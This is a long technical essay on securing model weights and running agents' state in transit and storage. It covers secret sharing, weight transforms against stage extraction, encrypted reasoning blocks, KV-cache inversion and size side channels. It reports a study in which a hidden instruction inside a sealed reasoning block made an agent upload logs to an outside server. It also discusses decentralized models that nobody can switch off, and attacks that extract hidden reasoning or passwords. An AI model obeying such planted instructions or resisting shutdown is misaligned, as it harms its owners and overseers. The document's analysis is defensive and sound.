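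A reply allows the sender to find the corrupt channels. In *Truly Efficient 2-Round Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Scheme*, Kurosawa and Suzuki use the fact that the false shares always come from the same few channels. In the simpler of their protocols, which takes three rounds, the sender first shares many random numbers. The recipient then chooses a small group of inconsistent results and sends them back over every channel. Most channels are honest, so the sender can find the true reply by majority vote and compare it with what it sent to learn which channels made changes. The sender then encrypts the real message with the random numbers that the recipient did not send back, and announces the corrupt channels along with the ciphertext.

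Total traffic in these protocols grows in proportion to the number of channels, so an owner would use the protocols only to deliver a 32-byte key and would send the encrypted checkpoint in the ordinary way.

Some relays may be able to read traffic without changing it, or the reverse. Dowden (2015), in *Secure Message Transmission in the Presence of a Fully Generalised Adversary*, works out the exact conditions for secure transmission when the adversary listens on one set of channels and disrupts another. For one-way transmission, the argument above gives a sufficient number of channels. If the adversary reads ℓ channels and alters d, a polynomial with ℓ random coefficients keeps the secret, and the recipient can correct the false shares if there are at least ℓ + 2d + 1 channels. For example, five channels are enough if the adversary reads two and alters one.

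### When the relays share an owner

All of these methods fail if too many relays collude, and the owner cannot check for this because collusion, like copying, leaves no trace. Relays may also share an owner. If one company owns three of five relays, a threshold of three gives no protection against that company.

Suppose each of five relays has a 5% chance of leaking its share, independently of the others. The chance that at least three leak is about 0.12%. If three of them run in the same cloud and a single intrusion there exposes all three, that chance rises to at least 5%.

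Relays with different owners can still fail together. They may rent machines from the same cloud, run software with the same flaw or have to obey the same court. A stolen administrator password also exposes the data if it opens all five storage services. Krawczyk's proposal for sending shares through a network assumes separate paths from sender to recipient, but all the shares normally pass through the sender's Internet provider.

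The owner should therefore set the threshold by counting independent companies. No company should hold enough shares to rebuild the secret, and the shares left after losing any one company should be enough to rebuild it. Two companies can't meet both conditions, because if the secret can be rebuilt after losing one, the other holds enough shares to read it. Three companies with one share each and a threshold of two meet both. For the 62 GB checkpoint, Krawczyk's method would store 31 GB at each company, or 93 GB in total.

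### Machines that must run the model

Secret sharing protects a checkpoint in transit and in storage, but whoever rebuilds it can read it, which is a problem when the machines running the model belong to strangers. One approach is to give each machine only part of the model. In pipeline parallelism, a common way to run large models, each machine holds a consecutive group of layers called a stage and passes its results to the machine with the next stage. No machine needs the whole model, although each can read its own stage.

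An attacker can still collect the stages over time by leaving and rejoining under new identities. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a defence for networks of volunteers or paid participants. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, a company that develops such networks. The proposed method keeps changing the weights so that stages collected at different times do not fit together.

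Single numbers can illustrate the principle. Suppose stage 1 multiplies its input by 6 and stage 2 multiplies the result by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The machines pick a random number, 2. Stage 1 multiplies its weight by 2 and stage 2 divides its weight by 2, which gives 12 and 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. They then repeat this with 3, which gives 36 and about 0.83, and the product is again 30. An attacker who took stage 1 after the first change and stage 2 after the second has 12 and 0.83, which multiply to about 10 instead of 30.

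In a real model, the random number is a matrix T that has an inverse. If V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first of the next, the machines replace

V with VT and U with T⁻¹U,

and then discard T. The product VU stays the same because T and T⁻¹ cancel. To combine stages from different times, an attacker needs the product of all the matrices in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. For a model with 1 billion weights, it has about 4.2 million entries. A participant does learn the matrix from its own latest step and can use it to connect two consecutive steps, so newcomers must wait two steps before they get a stage.

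### The chance of collecting every stage

Long and colleagues calculate how likely an attacker is to obtain a complete model. Let p be the fraction of all machines that the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of time steps, with one transform per step. Without the transforms, the attacker can collect the stages at any time, and the probability of getting them all is

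[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

With the transforms, they argue, the attacker must obtain every stage within three consecutive steps. The probability is then approximately

(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

If an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines and the model has ten stages with ten copies of each, then without transforms the attacker almost certainly has the whole model after 1,000 steps of 30 seconds, or a little over eight hours. With a transform every 30 seconds, the attacker's chance of success in a year is about 1 in 1.6 billion.

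The result depends heavily on p and R. Long and colleagues expect attackers to control up to 1% of the machines (p), and they expect networks to keep up to 100 copies of each stage (R). At both maximums, the exact version of the formula gives an attacker a 60% chance of extracting a ten-stage model in each three-step window, so extraction would take minutes. They recommend keeping 3pR below 0.2, but at that limit the chance of extracting a ten-stage model would still be about 4% per year.

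The second formula may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the attacker has to convert all the stages to the same time step. The attacker could instead leave the stages unchanged and insert a bridge matrix between each pair of neighbours. The attacker would then need only neighbouring stages from nearby steps, and could collect different pairs at different times. During inference, when the weights otherwise stay fixed, two copies of the same stage from different times are enough to calculate the bridge between them. Long and colleagues give a formula for collecting stages in pairs, but they apply it only to models without skip connections (paths that carry a layer's input past the layer). If that formula applied here, the attacker in the example would almost certainly succeed within a week.

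They also suggest keeping each machine at one stage for as long as it stays in the network, and favouring newcomers that have waited longest. Both measures would slow the attacker, but neither formula includes them.

### Tests of the transforms

Long and colleagues first tested whether repeated transforms change a model's behaviour by applying 10,000 of them to Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). At 32-bit precision, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk and applying every transform to that copy solved the problem.

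For the Llama model, they estimate that a transform every 30 seconds adds about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. One transform step took about 0.05 seconds, which is less than 0.2% of 30 seconds, so the 3% presumably includes a separate step for each of the model's layers.

The method also worked in training. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, reached nearly the same final loss with and without the transforms, and training took 1.6% longer with them. The method does not work with the training procedure Adam, because one of Adam's two running averages is of squared values, and squaring removes the signs that the machines would need to transform that average correctly. Long and colleagues used a different procedure, Muon.

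All these experiments simulated the network on a single machine, so they do not show how the method performs over real Internet connections or whether an attacker could learn anything useful from timing.

### Attacks on mismatched stages

An attacker might collect every stage of a model, but from different times. Long and colleagues built such a model from Llama 3.2, with a mismatch between every pair of neighbouring layers. Its perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model's. They then trained it further to see how quickly it would recover. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens (pieces of text) needed to train a new model to the same score, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

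These percentages refer to fairly short training runs. Training a new model to a perplexity of 17 took 20 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained the original Llama on trillions. The experiment therefore measures how much training is needed to regain a certain score on one collection of web text, not to recover all the original model's abilities.

A real network might also face attacks that are easier to carry out than the one tested. A network with ten stages has only nine mismatched boundaries, however many layers the model has, but Long and colleagues report results only for models with a mismatch at every layer. An attacker could also keep the stolen weights fixed and train only the bridge matrices, which have far fewer entries than the model.

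Another attack needs almost no training. If the same input passes through the network at two different times, the results X and X′ at a given boundary are related by

X′ = XB,

where B is the bridge matrix. An attacker who sees both can solve for B, provided X contains enough independent rows. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the model cheap to steal, but consider it impractical because inputs vary and take random routes. They also propose checking for machines that feed in false results. However, an attacker who is also a customer could send the same long text repeatedly until it had passed through the attacker's own machines at both times.

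This kind of evidence is much weaker than Krawczyk's proof. He showed that any efficient attack on his method, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, would also break the underlying encryption, and cryptographers have tried for decades to break ciphers such as AES. Long and colleagues have shown only that particular attacks took a lot of computation on small models. A better attack could reduce the 60% to almost nothing without contradicting any of their results.

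### A model that nobody can switch off

If the method works, it creates a different problem, because the model becomes harder to shut down. Long pointed out in an earlier paper, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), that a few people can shut down a model in a company's data centre by cutting the power. A model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay connected. Those who leave would have to give up the money they earn from it, and others could join to replace them.

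Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of such networks. During training, outsiders could try to ruin a dangerous model by joining the network and contributing bad updates, but this would be less effective against a network that checks its participants' work well. The last resort might be to physically disrupt the communication lines. Long still argues that these networks would reduce risk overall, because the training data and methods would be public and no single company would control the model. His company has a commercial interest in building them. The 2026 paper concedes that its method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety tests, and suggests that a diverse group of participants monitor the model together.

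To keep control, an owner can run one of the stages only on its own machines. The owner can then stop the model at any time, and an attacker who collects all the other stages still has to train a replacement for the missing one. But every request has to pass through the owner's machines, which must be fast enough to handle them all.

### Computing on shared or encrypted weights

Two cryptographic methods let machines run a model without being able to read it. Long and colleagues dismiss them as too resource-intensive at this scale but give no figures.

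Multi-party computation works directly on shares. To double the secret in the example, each relay doubles its share modulo 11. The shares 1, 8 and 4 become 2, 5 and 8, which are valid shares of 10. Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The product of two lines is a curve, which takes three shares to determine instead of two, so the machines have to exchange messages to get back to a line. A language model also contains steps other than addition and multiplication, and these take further rounds of messages. If a model had 64 layers and each needed ten rounds of 50 milliseconds, the machines would spend 32 seconds per token waiting for messages. The method still depends on the machines not colluding.

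Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one machine, which computes on encrypted data and produces an encrypted result. In *DeRelayL*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose it for a network whose participants take turns training a model. Others could test the encrypted model without being able to copy its weights. They describe the workflow but admit that some of the techniques are not yet mature.

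Computing on data encrypted this way is slow because each ciphertext contains a little random noise, which grows with every multiplication. The machine has to run a lengthy procedure to reduce the noise before it makes the data unreadable. The ciphertexts are also much larger than the numbers they contain, and the common schemes for this kind of arithmetic offer only addition and multiplication, so a program has to approximate every other step with polynomials. A GPU with attestation avoids these problems and loses only a few percent of its speed, but the data's owner has to trust the hardware.

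## Moving the state of a running agent

Unlike a checkpoint, which stays the same during transfer, a running agent's state changes with every step. It can also contain passwords and half-finished actions, so an exact copy isn't always what the owner needs at the destination.

### What has to move

| Part of the state | What it contains | What a relay gains by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Prompts, answers and the actions the model requested | The task, and any secret that someone typed or a tool printed |
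| Memory files | Notes the agent keeps between tasks | Facts about the owner collected over months |
| Tool results | Files, web pages and database records | Copies of the data the agent could see |
| Credentials | Passwords, API keys and access tokens | The ability to act as the agent |
| KV cache | The model's stored computation for the text so far | The text itself |
| Process memory | Everything the running program holds, including decrypted keys | All of the above |

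An agent can usually resume with the first three items and new credentials. The KV cache only saves time, and process memory is needed only if the owner wants to move the program mid-step.

Altering the state can be as harmful as reading it. If a relay adds one sentence to a memory file, the agent may treat that sentence as an instruction weeks later.

### New credentials at the destination

Copying a credential creates a second place from which someone can steal it. The old machine may keep its copy after the move, and a service can't distinguish requests made with the old copy from requests made with the new one. If the owner later revokes the credential because someone broke into the old machine, the agent on the new machine loses access too.

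Leaving credentials out of the saved state is safer. The destination creates a key pair and uses attestation to show what software it runs. The service that issues credentials then gives it a new token, tied to that key pair, and revokes the old one. Someone who copies the new token can't use it without the private key. The new token can also grant less access. For example, an agent that has finished searching a database and only has to write its report no longer needs the database password.

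If a tool printed a password, the transcript contains that password. The owner should therefore encrypt the transcript end to end and, after the move, replace every credential that may appear in it.

### Reasoning that only the provider can read

Part of the transcript may be unreadable even to the agent's owner. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they need that reasoning again in later steps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show it to customers in full. To avoid storing it, they can encrypt it with their own key and return it with the answer. The customer's software then sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next request.

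The three companies do this in different ways:

- OpenAI can store the conversation itself, in which case the client refers to it by an identifier. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, a client that turns storage off, or whose organisation has a zero-retention agreement, has to request encrypted reasoning items and pass them back. A code sample in OpenAI's *Conversation state* simply appends them to the message history.
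- Anthropic puts the encrypted reasoning in a field called a signature, as Anthropic's *Thinking* explains. Any readable text beside it is only a summary. The client must return the block unchanged while the model is using tools.
- Google attaches an encrypted "thought signature" to the model's tool calls. Google's *Thought signatures* states that Gemini 3 models reject a request if a signature is missing from the current turn, but the service doesn't check earlier turns. A documented placeholder skips the check for histories that come from another company's model, so a passed check doesn't prove that Gemini produced the whole history.

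The cryptographer Matthew Green tested the OpenAI and Anthropic blocks in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Changing any of the ciphertext caused an error, but an unmodified block worked in other conversations and even other accounts. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number reappeared after Green sent the block to a new session under a different account. Green inferred that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

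Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that most blocks also worked across different models from the same company. They used weaker models to reveal the reasoning of stronger ones, then applied this method to 6,708 agent transcripts that people had published with the sealed blocks still inside. About 5% of the transcripts leaked at least one sensitive item. In real users' sessions, the researchers found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 7 private keys. Of 704 sensitive items in those sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some secrets leaked because users had asked an agent to remove them before publication, and the model listed them in its hidden reasoning.

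The counts are approximate because the researchers had no original text to compare with their results and used a language model to identify the sensitive items. The recovered text does have the right length. Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of recovered length to the length the companies billed was 1.00 in a test on programming problems.

Sealed blocks can also carry instructions into an agent. Panfilov and colleagues put a block near the end of a long transcript that contained an instruction for the model to keep a log of its research and upload it to an outside server. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued from that transcript, it uploaded the log after every change. Checking the visible text could not have revealed the instruction, so an owner should resume only from transcripts whose origin they can verify.

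The companies have since changed their checks, and by August 2026 the attacks no longer worked. Panfilov and colleagues had recommended that the authentication tag cover the user and the conversation. With Anthropic's newest models, a block fails the check if the client has changed anything before it, such as the system prompt, the tool definitions or an earlier message. For four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked account.

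These restrictions affect authorised moves too. An owner who shortens a long transcript before sending it may lose the reasoning that follows the cut. The destination also needs a linked account and a compatible model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 can read Claude Opus 5.5's blocks on the company's own service, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's.

Even with these checks, the block is only partly hidden, because the model that continues the conversation works with the decrypted reasoning and might repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise against treating the blocks as confidential storage. People who publish a transcript should delete the blocks, but an owner who moves an agent has to keep them and should encrypt the entire transcript, including the sealed blocks, with a key the relays don't have.

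### Why an API router can read the requests

That layer protects the transcript between the owner's own machines, but the agent has to remove it before sending a request to the model. If the request goes through an API router, the router can read the request.

The router can't simply forward ciphertext, because it translates requests between companies' formats, counts tokens for billing and sends each request from its own account with the provider. If the customer encrypted the prompt with another key, neither the router nor the provider's ordinary interface could process it.

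Routers can interfere with an agent's state, including its sealed reasoning, even without malice. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how LiteLLM, which makes router software, spread requests across several OpenAI accounts. Follow-up requests failed when they reached an account with a different key, because OpenAI's service could not verify the sealed items. Three months later, Green found that blocks worked across accounts, so OpenAI may have enforced the restriction only in some settings. Poixe, an API router, avoids such errors by deleting all reasoning items and encrypted fields from its customers' requests. It warns that this may make some agents less consistent or cause them to change their plans repeatedly.

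A client that carries its own state sends the full transcript with every request, so a router that handles only the fiftieth request also receives the contents of the first forty-nine. With OpenAI's stored conversations, the client sends only the new message and an identifier, so the router receives less, but OpenAI keeps the conversation.

Anthropic's check on earlier messages catches some tampering by routers. If a router starts to alter the system prompt halfway through a conversation, the existing blocks will fail the check. If the router has made the same change since the first request, the blocks will pass, because the model produced all of them after the altered prompt. The check should expose the change if the customer later connects to Anthropic directly, because the original prompt won't match the blocks. The check doesn't protect the customer from a router that changes a tool call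 on its way back, since the router can restore the original version in the next request.

The tests by Liu and colleagues showed that a few routers inject malicious code. An owner can remove this risk by connecting directly to the provider. If a router is necessary, it should run in an attested area, as in the design by Xie and colleagues. The owner can also reduce the damage by keeping credentials out of the prompt and having each tool enforce its own limits, such as a maximum payment.

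### Encrypted checkpoints in agent frameworks

Between requests, agents often save their progress to a database or an orchestration service, which tracks what each program has to do next. Neither has to read the saved data, so end-to-end encryption works well.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can save an agent's state after each step. Developers can give it a serializer that encrypts the saved values with AES on the agent's machine before they reach the database. The conversation and checkpoint identifiers stay readable so that the database can find the right record.

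Temporal is an orchestration service that lets long-running programs continue after a crash. It records the inputs and results of every step, and a restarted program uses this record to resume where it stopped. Developers can add a "payload codec" that encrypts the inputs and results in their own programs before Temporal's server receives them. The server can still schedule each step, because it needs only the step's type and status.

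Even when payloads are encrypted, Temporal's server can still read workflow names and identifiers, search fields and the time of every step. It can also read error messages unless the developer turns on encryption for them separately. A workflow named "refund-jane-doe" therefore reveals the customer and the purpose, which a random identifier would avoid.

Encryption alone also doesn't tie a checkpoint to a particular agent. If two agents share a key, the database can swap their checkpoints and both will still decrypt. The developer can prevent this by including the agent's identifier and the checkpoint number as associated data. The tag check then fails if the checkpoint belongs to another agent or has the wrong number.

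### Recovering prompts from a KV cache

For each token, a language model computes two lists of numbers in every layer, called a key and a value, and stores them in a cache for use with later tokens. These keys are unrelated to encryption keys. Large services often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so they have to send the cache from the first group to the second.

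Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, and each key or value consists of 1,024 two-byte numbers. One token therefore takes

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

and a transcript of 100,000 tokens takes 13.1 GB, although the text itself is less than a megabyte.

The numbers look meaningless, but anyone with the model's weights can turn them back into text. In the first layer, the value for a token t is

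v = norm(E(t))·W,

where E(t) is the list of numbers that represents the token, "norm" rescales it and W is a fixed matrix of weights. Neither the token's position nor the surrounding text affects v. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an attacker can compute v for all of them in advance and store the results in a table of about 263 MB. To read a stolen cache, the attacker looks up each value in the table.

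Removing the first layer from the cache would not be enough. Deeper layers depend on the preceding text but not on later text, so an attacker who knows the first nine tokens can try all 128,256 candidates for the tenth, keep the one whose cache matches, and continue with the eleventh.

Luo, Shao and colleagues carried out attacks of this kind in *Shadow in the Cache* (2025). One inverts the matrices, which works only for models whose matrices have an inverse. Another compares the stolen cache with candidate tokens. A third loads the cache into the model and adds an instruction to repeat the earlier text. They propose a defence called KV-Cloak, which uses secret matrices to scramble the cache in a way the server can undo when it needs the data. They report that it reduced the recovered text to noise, with little effect on speed or accuracy.

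A relay that only stores or forwards the cache doesn't compute with it, so ordinary authenticated encryption is a better choice than KV-Cloak, and its security has had far more scrutiny. Decrypting 13.1 GB takes a little over two seconds at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured. The associated data should identify the user, the conversation and the exact model version. Otherwise a relay could substitute another conversation's cache, and the model would continue from text that doesn't appear in the transcript.

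The owner can also skip sending the cache and have the destination recompute it from the transcript. For the 100,000 tokens above, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or roughly ten seconds on a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. Sending the cache at INTELLECT-2's transfer rate would take three minutes. Moving the cache saves time only over a much faster connection, such as one inside a data centre, where the owner is also more likely to control the machines in between.

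### Moving a whole virtual machine

Live migration moves a virtual machine while its programs keep running. The host copies the memory, then copies whatever changed in the meantime, and repeats this until little is left. It then pauses the machine briefly to send the rest.

Suppose a virtual machine has 16 GB of memory, its programs change 20 MB of that memory per second, and the connection carries 74 MB per second. The first copy takes 217 seconds, during which up to 4.3 GB changes. Copying those changes takes 59 seconds, and each further round is shorter. After five rounds, about 23 MB remain, so pausing the machine to copy them takes a third of a second. If the programs changed memory faster than the connection could carry it, the rounds would never get shorter.

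For an ordinary virtual machine, the host can read everything it copies. Intel's TDX allows a protected machine to migrate without giving the host access to its memory. A small protected helper program runs at each end, and the handover works as follows:

1. The two helpers check each other's attestation and the migration policy, then agree on encryption keys.
2. Intel's trusted software on the source encrypts and authenticates each page of memory, and the host carries the ciphertext to the destination.
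3. The host pauses the virtual machine and sends the last changed pages, along with the state of the processor.
4. The source issues a start token, which allows the destination to run the machine. From then on, the source can't resume its own copy unless the destination sends back an abort token, which shows that it has given up.

The tokens ensure that only one copy runs. If the host withholds the abort token after a failed migration, neither side can continue, so the design protects against duplication but doesn't guarantee availability. AMD's SEV-SNP gives a similar role to a "migration agent", another protected machine that enforces the policy and handles the transfer.

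Migration also gives attackers more opportunities. Google and Intel jointly reviewed TDX 1.5, the version with live migration, and reported five vulnerabilities in February 2026. The most serious, CVE-2025-30513, let a dishonest host switch a machine into debug mode during migration and read all its memory. The host could start the migration after the machine had passed attestation and received its keys, when there was the most to steal. Intel has released a fix.

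The destination's attestation also has to be trustworthy. An attacker who has extracted a processor's signing key, as in TEE.fail, could pass off an unprotected machine as a legitimate destination and receive the whole memory.

An owner who doesn't need live migration can turn it off when creating the virtual machine. The attestation evidence includes this setting, so a key service can refuse to release keys to machines that allow migration. Most agents can instead save an encrypted checkpoint between steps and resume in a new virtual machine. This moves much less data and lets the owner issue new credentials, whereas live migration copies the old ones with the rest of memory.

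### Old copies, second copies and repeated actions

A relay can misuse an agent's state without reading it. It can return an old checkpoint, so the agent loses its record of what it did after that checkpoint, or give the same checkpoint to two machines, so two copies of the agent run at once. An agent may also repeat an action after an ordinary crash. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. Temporal reuses recorded results, but it may run a payment step again if the machine crashes after making the payment and before reporting it.

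Take an agent that pays invoices. The owner runs a small lease service on a machine they control. It stores the number of the latest checkpoint and issues leases, which are numbered permissions to run the agent. A lease is single-use: only one machine can claim it, and the lease is tied to that machine's key pair. The payment tool accepts requests only under the current lease. Machine A holds lease 7, and the agent is about to pay €500 for invoice 1234:

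1. Machine A saves checkpoint 41, which lists the payment as pending, and the lease service sets its counter to 41.
2. Machine A requests the payment under the identifier "invoice 1234". The tool pays and records the identifier.
3. Machine A loses its connection before it can save checkpoint 42.
4. The owner decides to move the agent. The lease service cancels lease 7 and tells the payment tool to accept only lease 8.
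5. Machine B presents checkpoint 41 and claims lease 8.
6. Machine B finds the payment still pending and requests it again. The tool recognises the identifier, returns the first receipt and sends no money.

The same arrangement deals with the other failures.

| What happens | What prevents harm |
|---|---|
| A relay gives machine B the old checkpoint 40 | The counter is at 41, so the service refuses the lease |
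| A relay also gives checkpoint 41 to machine C | Machine B has already claimed the lease |
| Machine A reconnects and tries to pay invoice 1235 | The tool no longer accepts lease 7 |
| Machine B requests the payment for invoice 1234 again | The tool has recorded the identifier |

The owner needs all three protections. Machine B has a valid lease and starts from the latest checkpoint when it repeats the payment, so only the identifier prevents a double payment. Identifiers alone wouldn't stop machines A and B from paying different invoices at the same time and together exceeding the agent's budget.

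The counter must be stored outside the agent's state, because restoring an old state would also restore an old counter. The lease service must notify the payment tool of lease 8 before machine B starts. If the tool rejected lease 7 only after receiving the first request under lease 8, machine A could still make payments until then.

The identifier should come from the invoice, not the agent's request. Language models don't always produce the same output twice, so after resuming, the agent might split the payment into two instalments of €250. If each instalment got a new identifier, the tool would pay both on top of the original €500. With one identifier per invoice, the tool can detect that it has already paid the invoice in full.

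If the lease service fails, no new machine can take over the agent. An owner who bypasses the service to keep the agent going risks running two copies.

Many tools, including most email systems, don't recognise repeated requests. If the agent records an email as sent before sending it, a crash between the two steps may mean the email never goes out, while recording it afterwards may lead to a duplicate if the agent crashes first. A duplicate reminder does little harm, but for an irreversible action such as a bank transfer, the agent should stop and have a person check whether the first attempt succeeded.

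## What the sizes of fragments reveal

A relay that can't decrypt a checkpoint can still count its bytes and subtract the encryption's fixed overhead to find the exact length of the plaintext. Depending on how the owner divides and compresses the data, these lengths can reveal a model's architecture, how its training is going, or whether the owner has a copy of a particular file.

### From file size to architecture

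A file's total size gives the number of weights only if the observer knows the number format. A 62 GB file could hold 31 billion weights at 16 bits each, 62 billion at 8 bits, or 124 billion at 4 bits. An observer can often narrow this down, because many private models are fine-tuned versions of a few public ones, and fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights unchanged. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes 16.06 GB and Qwen3 8B takes 16.38 GB, so a private checkpoint of 16.06 GB is probably a fine-tuned Llama.

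Size can also suggest what the recipient will do with the file. A checkpoint for resuming training is about seven times as large as the 16-bit weights alone because it contains extra data. A machine that receives 112 GB will probably continue training the model, while one that receives 16 GB will probably run it.

The sizes of individual tensors say much more. Suppose an owner stores each tensor of a model like Llama 3.1 8B as a separate encrypted object. The relay would see these lengths, after subtracting the encryption's overhead:

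| Tensor | Shape | Bytes | Number of tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding and output | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 | 2 |
| Feed-forward | 14,336 × 4,096 | 117,440,512 | 96 |
| Attention query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 64 |
| Attention key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 8,388,608 | 64 |
| Normalisation | 4,096 | 8,192 | 65 |

The relay sees only the last two columns but can work out the others. The smallest objects are 8,192 bytes each, enough for 4,096 two-byte numbers, so the model's width is 4,096. Dividing the largest object's size by 8,192 bytes gives the vocabulary size, 128,256 tokens. The same group of sizes repeats 32 times, once per layer. The key matrix is a quarter of the size of the query matrix, so four query heads share each key head.

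If the owner instead encrypts the whole file in 1 MiB segments, the relay receives 15,316 equal segments and a shorter last one, and their sizes reveal only the file's total size.

CryptoTensors leaves the file's header readable, so the relay can read each tensor's name, number type and shape without any arithmetic. An entry might list "model.layers.0.self_attn.k_proj.weight", BF16 and 1,024 × 4,096. If the owner encrypts only the fine-tuned tensors, the relay can also see from the header which layers the owner changed, and can identify the base model by comparing the unencrypted tensors with public ones. Encrypting the entire file again, header included, with segmented encryption would hide all this until the recipient removed that outer layer.

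A competitor who knows the architecture can tell which public model the owner built on, and someone who plans to attack the private model can practise on that public one. Knowing the architecture doesn't help anyone decrypt the weights.

### Patches that contain only the changed weights

The size of a sparse patch depends on the training as well as the architecture. In PULSESync, Miahi and Belilovsky's patching method, patches are small because of rounding.

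BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 1 and 2 they are 1/128 apart, and between 8 and 16 they are 1/16 apart. A weight rounds to the nearest of these values, so a weight that starts exactly on one has to move by half the gap before its rounded value changes. For a weight w, this distance is roughly

|w| / 256.

A single training step is usually much smaller. Adam typically changes each weight by about the learning rate, a step-size setting that is around 0.000003 in this kind of training. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004, which takes 13 steps in the same direction. The trainer's 32-bit master copy accumulates these small changes in the meantime.

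At this learning rate, a single step is likely to change the rounded value only for weights smaller than about 0.00077. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95 to 98% of the weights were larger. They found that even more of the weights, about 99%, stayed unchanged, partly because successive steps often push a weight in opposite directions. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, so the gradients themselves were not sparse.

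To make a patch, PULSESync compares the rounded checkpoint with the previous one and lists the position and new value of every changed weight. It then replaces each position with the distance from the one before, which is a smaller number, and compresses the result. Rounding errors don't build up because the patch contains the weights' new values rather than the differences from their old ones.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similar shares of changed weights in models of up to 671 billion parameters. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a third system on two Qwen3 models.

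| System | Weights in the model | Changed per update | Full copy | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSESync | 7 billion | about 1% | 14 GB | 140 MB |
| SparseRL-Sync | 30 billion | 0.6% | 61 GB | about 0.6 GB, calculated |
| SparseRL-Sync | 671 billion | 0.8% | 1,342 GB | 31 GB uncompressed, calculated |
| AReaL-DTE | 30 billion | under 2% | 44.5 GB, compressed | 2.5 to 2.9 GB |

The two systems with 30-billion-weight models use nearly the same Qwen3 model, but AReaL-DTE's patches are more than four times as large. This is partly because AReaL-DTE stores each position as a four-byte number, while Hu and colleagues' calculation assumes two-byte distances between positions. More weights may also have changed in the AReaL-DTE experiments.

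The systems also find the changes differently. SparseRL-Sync records every position that changes between two updates and sends them all, even if a weight has returned to its old value, so patches tend to grow with the number of training steps they cover. AReaL-DTE calculates the previous weights from Adam's running averages instead of keeping a copy, which saves memory. When no weight has changed, it publishes no patch, which a relay can notice.

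### What an encrypted patch may reveal about training

None of these three papers examines what a relay could learn from encrypted patches, so what follows is an inference from their measurements. Hu and colleagues give the size of a patch as approximately

ρ × N × b,

where ρ is the share of weights that changed, N is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes per changed weight. A relay can estimate N from a full checkpoint and b from the software, if it is public. Hu and colleagues calculate 3.2 bytes per changed weight with compression. A 605 MB patch for a model with 30.5 billion weights would then mean that about 0.62% of them changed.

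The share of weights that change depends partly on the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models at several rates and found that more weights changed at higher ones. They also raised the rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of each run. Almost no weights changed at first, but the share rose to about 2% around step 20 and then settled between 0.5 and 1% over the next 20 to 30 steps. A relay operator who saw patch sizes rise and fall this way could guess that a new run had begun.

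The size of a single patch is poor evidence of the exact learning rate. In a live training run, Miahi and Belilovsky used a third of the learning rate from their main experiments, and patches shrank from about 1/79 to 1/130 of a full copy. They attribute this to the lower rate, but the 1/79 figure averages several models, and each patch in the live run could cover up to eight training steps.

The number format matters even more. For one model, Hu and colleagues found that 0.07% of the weights changed at 8-bit precision, 0.6% in BF16 and 2.4% in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16. The share can also change during a run. In BF16, it fell from about 0.75% to below 0.56% over the first eight updates.

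A relay could also make a reasonable guess at the learning rate without measuring anything, because Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 0.000005. A sudden change in patch size during a run is more informative, because it suggests that the owner changed the learning rate, the number format or the number of steps per update.

If the owner encrypted the changes to each tensor separately, the relay could estimate how much each layer had changed and which layers the owner had frozen. Encrypting the whole patch as one stream avoids this larger leak. The owner could also hide the patch's size by sending a full copy of the model instead of a sparse patch, but each update would take much longer. Peng and colleagues calculate that, at 1 gigabit per second, an update of the 30-billion-weight model takes 71 to 80 seconds with AReaL-DTE, compared with 18 minutes for a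 full copy.

### Compression before encryption

Encrypted data looks random and doesn't compress, so an owner who wants a smaller file has to compress it before encrypting it. The encrypted file's length then depends on the file's contents as well as its original size. Most compression programs replace a repeated string with a short reference to the earlier copy, and an attacker can use this to test guesses about the contents.

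Suppose an agent's transcript contains the line "password: tulip", and an attacker controls a web page that the agent reads into the same transcript. If the page contains "password: t", the compression program can match one more character than if it contains "password: x", so the compressed file may be slightly shorter. An attacker who can see the file's size tries one letter after another until the file shrinks, then moves on to the second letter. The cryptographer John Kelsey described such leaks in 2002, and in 2012 the CRIME attack used the effect to steal login cookies from encrypted web traffic.

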